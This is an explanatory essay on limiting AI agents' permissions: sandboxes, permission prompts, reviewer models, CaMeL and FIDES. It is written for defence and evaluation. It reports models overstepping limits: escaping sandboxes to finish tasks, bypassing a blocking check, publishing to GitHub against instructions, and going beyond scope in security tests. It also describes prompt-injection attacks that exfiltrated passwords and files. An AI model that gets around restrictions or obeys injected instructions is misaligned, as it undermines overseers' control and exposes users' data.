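A single restriction sometimes caused much of the drop in success rate. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, succeeded 71.9% of the time with no restrictions and 56.6% when it lost only its administrator rights. Adding the limits on files and websites lowered the rate to 53.9%. An organisation that wants fixed limits can therefore learn a lot by testing them one at a time.

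Permissions are easier to tailor to each task for agents than for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could revise them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a new set of permissions each time. This helps with anything the request implies. The programmer's request implied access to the project folder and the public registry, but not to a font package or a private registry.

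### Broad limits, set beforehand

Claude Code's sandbox sets limits for a whole session. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent can work freely within these limits, and the user is asked only when it tries to go outside them, for example to reach a new website. The programmer updating the library would be asked about the websites of the library and the font installer, but not about the project's files.

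Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after it introduced the sandbox. This makes the agent much more convenient to use, and the remaining prompts are more likely to concern something unusual. But the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, since a sandbox that allowed everything would remove all the prompts and provide no protection.

People who set permissions in advance tend to allow too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Agents given too much access do not reliably restrain themselves. In a test with 544 scenarios, six of eleven models chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

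A strict permission list can also fail by blocking legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test of such a list on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. The list cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models tested, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone the user had never paid before. The size of the drop is uncertain, with only 20 trials per setting, but the cause is the same as in the library example, since a list of past payees cannot include a new one. On one of the models, no attack had succeeded even without the list, so adding it reduced success on ordinary tasks with no measurable gain in security.

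### Asking each time

A permission prompt shows the user the actual command and lets them decide when the need arises. In principle, this suits an agent's changing needs better than any list of permissions fixed in advance. But Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

The approval rate alone does not prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. If two of 200 prompts are for dangerous commands, a user who reads them all and refuses only those two approves 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful users would also have a high approval rate.

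Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This shows that people are willing to say no to the agent. But a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of attention.

Better evidence comes from showing people a prompt they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

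The testers were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the fall during a session, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. But the overall result is so low that prompts would be a strong protection only if real users were several times more careful than the testers.

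Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic reports that they let the agent proceed without asking about twice as often, but also interrupt it more often while it is working. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and describes the rise in interruptions as small.

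Watching an agent and interrupting it when something goes wrong can be a sensible use of limited attention. A user who sees the agent rewriting the wrong part of a project can stop it and undo the changes. Interrupting helps less once the agent has sent a file to a stranger. The user must also understand what the agent is doing, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

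### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without review. Most other actions go to a reviewing model, unless one of the user's narrower permission rules already allows them. The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

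The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the web pages and files the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in them cannot reach it directly. It also does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. These limits can also deprive the reviewer of useful context. In the library example, it would see the agent trying to contact an unfamiliar website, but not the installer's message that gave the reason.

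By default, the reviewer lets the agent install packages already on the project's list, which includes the charting library but not the new font package. It also blocks an agent that responds to a login error by searching the computer for other passwords, as one of Anthropic's own agents did. The agent updating the reporting package should therefore ask the programmer for access to the private registry, even if a settings file contains a working password.

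Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it caught about 83%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The quick judgement alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions instead of 17%, but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid most of these needless blocks.

A sample of 52 is too small to estimate the catch rate precisely, but the kind of mistake is more informative. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

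Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, doing much better than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that they had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. These commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, which may be why auto mode did better on them than on the 52 real cases.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, including the work they were doing.

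The results on prompt injection are weaker evidence for auto mode than they first appear. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even when Claude Code skipped its permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

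According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. For safety, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skipped the checks and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully read every command. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

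### Rules written for each task

Auto mode judges actions as they come up. Researchers have also had a model write a list of permissions for one task, and ordinary software then enforces that list. The model may write a bad list, but an injected instruction cannot make the software ignore it.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes the full list of an agent's permissions before the agent starts. The model that writes the list is given the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and the user's email contacts, but not the contents of emails, which an attacker might have written. For each command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, with what inputs, and why.

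Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with files and email, running each five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no restrictions and 12.0 with Conseca, about the same as under a fixed rule that prohibited only deletion. Under a fixed rule against changing anything, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. In a small security test, they planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

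That exception shows the difficulty with writing the list first. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the permissions it needs depend on an email that Conseca's list-writing model must not read. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation. For the library update, the model would have to write its list without seeing the error messages that show which permissions the agent will need later.

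Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, lets an agent's permissions change during the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

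Before any change takes effect, a program called a solver checks whether the new list would allow any tool call that the old one refused. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it happens automatically. The solver uses only logic, so even a model that an attacker has fooled cannot widen the list without approval. In the example, an injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger would need permission to send email, which the solver would flag as an expansion.

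On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing task success. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would see few questions.

Most of the protection in these results must have come from the model writing sensible lists, because Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The first list, with no later changes, brought successful attacks down to 2.5%, which suggests that most AgentDojo tasks are fairly predictable from the request. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but that reviewer was supposed to be highly aware of security. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in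 a session, so asking real users fewer questions would probably help, but it would not make them reliable.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a separate run of Progent with hand-written lists, in which no attacks succeeded either. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks. Hand-written lists are practical for a benchmark with a known set of tasks, but less so for an assistant that might receive any request.

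Other designs differ mainly in what they fix first. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design called CapScope. Before any of the project has been read, CapScope predicts the most authority a coding agent should need. This protects the prediction from hostile text in the project, but the prediction misses needs that only the project would reveal. The agent can pass some of its authority to helper agents, but never more than the predicted total.

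MiniScope works with the permissions that online services grant to apps. Some of these include others. Permission to edit a calendar, for example, might include permission to read it. MiniScope uses this ordering and a measure of cost to choose the smallest set for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is only one best answer, and there may be more than one. An agent might be able to find a meeting's date in either the user's calendar or their email. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is more private.

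The right permissions can also vary for the same piece of software. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs. An action necessary for one task may be excessive for another, even within the same skill. *SkillScope* found excessive access in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. Limits matched to the task cut excessive actions by 88.56% while legitimate tasks still worked.

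Stricter rules can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another AgentDojo test, in which the agent completed 83.7% of these tasks when a model chose a list of tools for each one. Under rules that also considered where the data for each action had come from, it completed 62.5%. A still stricter policy, which labelled data by secrecy and trustworthiness, reduced this to 33.2%, a rate at which few people would keep using an assistant.

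Results from different systems are hard to compare because researchers use different agents, tasks and attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these limits, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent's tools can also change after the user has approved them. Anthropic distinguishes between tools installed on the user's computer and those that run on someone else's. A user can inspect a local tool's code and keep a particular version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time, without the user installing anything.

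Suppose the programmer approves an online service that looks up documentation for charting libraries. On Monday the service returns the relevant page. On Wednesday a new owner changes it to store every query and insert instructions for the agent into its answers. The entry in the permission list is the same and the agent makes the same kind of tool call, but the programmer's approval now covers a version of the service they have never examined.

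This is less of a concern for Ghostscript's users. Its operators come with the installed copy and change only when someone updates it. A document cannot replace the code behind an operator unless it exploits a flaw. A permission that names an operator therefore refers to much the same thing from one job to the next.

Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory, and advises people to treat others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. A trial can reveal that a tool is already malicious, but not whether it will become malicious later. Software could record a remote tool's description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the description changes, but the operator might change the tool without changing the description. Where a local version exists, keeping a fixed copy gives the user stability closer to Ghostscript's, but the user then has to install security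 updates and decide each time whether to trust the new version.

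## What if the harm lies in actions that are allowed?

A permission list covers what a program may access, whatever the purpose. Suppose the office manager lets the invoice agent send email so that it can ask suppliers about missing due dates. An injected instruction can make the agent use the same permission to send one supplier's prices to a competitor. Even if the list is correct and the sandbox enforces it perfectly, the prices still leave the company. Limiting email to known suppliers might not help, because the competitor may be one of them.

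### The compiler and the billing file

The Ghostscript procedures that used their powers on a document's behalf were confused deputies. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper in which Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. To let it save these statistics, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, which also held the billing records.

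One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names. It could not refuse every file in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there, or every file in its own, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Old SAFER's developers had much the same trouble with their list of dangerous operators.

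Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Tymshare let it write the statistics, and the customer let it write the debugging output, but the compiler could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not give it one.

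The invoice agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the manager's authority over the folder and the mail account, and it reads text from suppliers who don't have that authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates", and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

Capabilities would probably help less with agents than with the compiler. The compiler's programmers decided in advance which output went to which file, and a customer could supply only a name. An agent's model chooses each action after reading the stranger's text. The agent may have a good reason to hold a capability to send mail and still send the wrong message.

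It therefore matters what influenced the model's decision. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks. They related this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence things that should be trustworthy.

### Who receives the page

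PostScript had a mild form of this problem. Every document must be able to draw on the page, so no restricted mode could forbid drawing. A document that draws a private letter on the page reveals little if only the letter's owner sees it, but a web service may return the page to the document's author. As Ned recognised in 1991 when worrying about fax gateways, the harm depends on who receives the page. SAFER's lists cannot reflect that.

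New SAFER keeps the problem small by letting documents read few files. Artifex could remove the shared temporary directory from the default lists because few documents need it. An agent's developer often can't restrict access in the same way, because the office manager wants the agent to read private invoices and also write to people outside the company.

### Two leaks at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic described two cases in which data left through actions that its products permitted. The first involved Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine could contact only approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the address was on the approved list.

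Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing an address allows every function the service at that address offers. The entry that let Cowork contact the model also let it store files in a stranger's account. Similarly, a programmer might allow a code-sharing site so that the agent can download a library, but this would also let the agent publish the company's code there.

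Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second check, on whose account a request uses. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. Anthropic's servers could not make this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software. The fix resembles Hardy's remedy in that a request now needs the right authority as well as a permitted address.

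The second case was a controlled exercise inside the company in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt covered routine set-up work, but it also included an instruction to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

The figure comes from a single, carefully written prompt, so it is not a general success rate for such attacks. But it shows that the model's own defences could do little, because they compare the agent's actions with what the user appears to want, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same with that script.

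Limits on access were the only defence that would have worked. One limit could have stopped Claude from reading the password file, and another could have blocked the outgoing request, whatever the reason for it. The set-up work probably needed neither the passwords nor that address, so a stricter list would have hardly affected the employee's work. Cowork was harder to protect because the attacker used an address that the product needed. Access limits are therefore most useful for removing permissions that a task doesn't need. The remaining permissions need some other protection.

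These leaks are also hard to discover afterwards, because the log contains only a successful, authorised request. When Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so they added a marker to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Sending Bob a document

Another approach is to record where data came from and restrict what an agent may do with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, explains that the danger can come from "influence, not content alone". An instruction to send a document is harmless when the user gives it but may be an attack when it appears in an email.

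Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it handles a user's request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request but never the notes, and writes a program something like this:

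```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(document, recipient=address)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the second model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter for a restricted form of Python. The interpreter can track where each value came from and who may read it.

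The first line fetches the notes. Other people can edit them, so the interpreter treats them as untrusted. On the next two lines, the reading model extracts the document's name and Bob's address, and the interpreter records that both came from the notes. The fourth line fetches the document. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email. If the user already trusts the address, the document is sent. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

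Now suppose an attacker has added to the notes an instruction to use a different address. The planning model never sees the instruction, so the program gains no new steps, but the reading model might still return the attacker's address. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 would then send the document to the attacker. CaMeL blocks the send because the address came from untrusted notes and is not one the user trusts.

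The attacker might instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives the payroll file. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this, so the user would also need a policy that a document may be sent only to people who already have access to it. A plain permission to send email would have allowed all three messages.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges as a limitation. It also warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to accept everything, and it says that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

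### Combining labels

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

When FIDES combines data, it combines the labels too. If Ana, Bob and Chen may read one report, and Bob, Chen and Dee may read another, only Bob and Chen may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted if either report is untrusted.

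Two main rules use these labels. A tool call with serious consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if it is based on trusted data. Information can go to a group chat or a list of email recipients only if everyone in the chat or on the list is allowed to read it.

An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under these rules, because reading one untrusted email would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text where the planning model can't read it and gives the model a name for the text. The planning model can use that name to pass the text to a tool, or to a separate model that can read it but has no tools.

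The planning model can also request an answer in a restricted form. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry if any email proposes a meeting, the planning model needs only a yes or no. An attacker might make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules, none succeeded against either, but the rules made it much harder for the ordinary agent to do its work. These are the shares of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking:

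| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without the rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks. The rules rarely interfered with these tasks, but GPT-4o had trouble using the stored text. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at greater length, FIDES completed 68% of them.

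The perfect security result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

FIDES also does not prevent indirect leaks, in which an observer infers private information from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against these leaks too restrictive, because it would in effect bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it read private information.

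### The cost in unfinished tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later test in which an adapted version of CaMeL let none of 629 attacks succeed but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The competing system SecureClaw, which chooses its steps as it goes, completed 59 tasks but did not stop every attack.

Much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from its data policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. With the policies off, it completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with each. The sample is small, but a drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

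Some of the lost tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids. In one, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The policy blocks the payment, even when the bill is real, because the details come from an untrusted file.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can mark untrusted data as acceptable for such a purpose. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking runs, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user told the agent to pay a bill from a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The real bill would have come from the same file, so tracking the source could not distinguish it from the false one. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of attack from what their system was meant to stop.

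Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. A program can reveal a secret by leaving something unchanged. If it changes a public note only when an account balance is low, an unchanged note reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value, so it misses this leak. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that their own language covers such cases, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

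The other large drawback comes from planning before the agent has read anything. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without data policies in systems where one agent assigns work to others. Most of the failures they examined happened because the plan could not change in response to what the agents found. The programmer's library update would have the same problem, since nobody knew about the font package beforehand. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

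Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a confused deputy problem between the agents. Each agent kept untrusted data away from its own planning model, but could include that data in the instructions it wrote for another agent. The second agent's planning model then treated the instructions, including the untrusted data, as trusted. They fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

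Attackers can also exploit choices that a plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear there, about 40 per plan compared with about four on AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

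An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan, but can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent then follows the plan to its branch for real cookie notices and clicks through to the attacker's website. The plan allowed that click, and so would a permission list that allowed clicking.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

These designs would be hard to justify if models reliably ignored injected instructions, and models have quickly become better at this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Anthropic reports much lower rates for the later Opus 4.7, at most about 6% even after 100 attempts, though the two tests may not be the same. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that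 Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

If every attack attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 was 63%, probably because attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed fairly easily in others. A low average can therefore hide a few situations in which a patient attacker is likely to succeed.

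The type of work also makes a large difference. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

Human attackers have also kept getting past models' defenses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

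The participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, so the rates are probably higher than in practice. But many of the harmful actions were close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark an urgent message as read so the user would miss a deadline. Almost any permission list for an email assistant would allow it to mark messages as read.

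A strong model may be enough protection for work where little can go wrong. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL brought no measurable gain in security. They warn that attacks adapted to the model might have succeeded. The case for CaMeL is stronger when an agent handles valuable data and reads messages from the public, since attackers can keep trying. Willison considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work.

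Better models also make systems like CaMeL and FIDES more practical. FIDES completed more tasks with o1 than with GPT-4o, and CaMeL reduced task completion less for the strongest models than for the average model. If that continues, unfinished tasks will be less of a reason for developers to avoid these systems, even as the models themselves become harder to fool.

Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does little when the user passes those instructions on. The employee at Anthropic pasted in the researcher's prompt, and the user in the banking test told the agent to pay whatever the file described. Keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach would have protected the employee regardless of the model. Someone still has to check whether the bill in the banking test is real.

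## What happens after a refusal?

A document and an agent carry on differently after a permission list blocks an action. Suppose the five-squares document also tries to load a company logo from a directory that isn't on Ghostscript's read list. Ghostscript blocks the read and raises an error. The job normally ends there unless the document's author has used PostScript's `stopped` operator, which lets the document continue after an error, for example by drawing a sixth square in place of the logo. Either way, the author determined what would happen before the reader opened the file.

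Suppose the office manager's agent may not search the web, and it tries to look up an exchange rate because the ninth invoice is in Swiss francs. The surrounding software returns the refusal to the model as text. With the task still unfinished, the model then chooses its next tool call, which nobody wrote in advance. It might leave the entry blank and tell the manager, find the exchange rate on another invoice, or look for another way onto the internet.

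Taking the rate from another invoice is probably what the manager would want. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, when the policy ruled out the usual solution to a task, it allowed another in most cases. An agent that gave up at its first refusal might have failed many of those tasks. Persistence is therefore useful, as long as the agent can tell a permitted alternative from a way around the restriction, which depends on the restriction's purpose. If the manager blocked web searches to keep the invoices private, taking a rate from the same folder respects that purpose, but finding another route to the internet does not.

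### Authors who try again

A well-built limit should arguably hold whatever an agent does after a refusal, because the people attacking SAFER adapted too. Ormandy found ways past one fix after another in 2018. Anyone can install Ghostscript at home and test a document against it a thousand times before sending it to a victim, so the document can benefit from earlier refusals even though it can't invent a new approach itself. A limit that stops attackers who prepare this way should also stop an agent that makes a few hundred attempts in an afternoon. Anthropic similarly argues that passwords kept out of a sandbox are safe whether the threat is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected path.

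Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a search of recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources in evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling. Models did exploit mistakes in how people had configured the sandbox, but they did not compromise any outside system.

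However, the argument assumes a limit that holds, and SAFER repeatedly failed against document authors who adapted. Stronger barriers can fail too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, explains that the company tested the barriers around training with its strongest models, which found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. Virtual machines are still among the best barriers available, but their good record against human attackers may not carry over to the newest models.

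An agent is better placed to get around a restriction than a document's author. The author usually has to guess which version of Ghostscript a server runs and how it is configured. An agent with a command line can examine the computer and adjust its next attempt to what it finds.

### Going round a limit without an attacker

If Ghostscript refuses a harmless newsletter access to a picture, the newsletter doesn't try another way to get it, but a well-meaning agent might. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around "restrictions nobody thought to write down". Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox just to finish a task.

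OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits and returned to the user, while a newer one, built to work alone for long periods, often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. In another case, after an automatic check blocked an attempt, the model found a way past the check, and its output stated openly that this was the aim.

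Neither case involved an attacker. The published result was a real advance, and other participants in the benchmark built on it. But OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports similar behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some restrictions protected data that required a fee or an access token, and others limited Claude's web-fetching tool. Claude also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

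These cases are especially relevant to everyday agents because the work was ordinary. In *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026) explains that the agents were solving problems that involved finding material online. The office manager's agent would also search online to find an exchange rate.

More serious incidents have come from security tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a simulated system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK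 government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

The rate of nine in 43 should not be applied to an office assistant, because the institute had asked for an attack, deliberately left internet access on, and tested the model without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The rate in everyday use appears to be far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of getting round restrictions at less than 0.01% of outputs. But at a company whose agents produce a million outputs a day, even a rate just below that would mean nearly 100 cases a day, and monitoring may miss some.

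### Removing the connection

Both companies responded partly by removing access altogether. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) says the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. According to Сизов, Anthropic also said that its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for web search and computer use.

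OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new measures in November. Frontier training now takes place offline, and the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

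This is close to Metzger's 2018 proposal to build Ghostscript without the features that SAFER blocked. It suits training and testing, where developers can often supply in advance the material a model needs, but it would not suit the office manager, whose agent has to write to suppliers.

### Failing the task instead

Another approach is to train the model to accept failure. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). PostScript has nothing like this, because an interpreter runs the next instruction. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to know whether the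 rule works.

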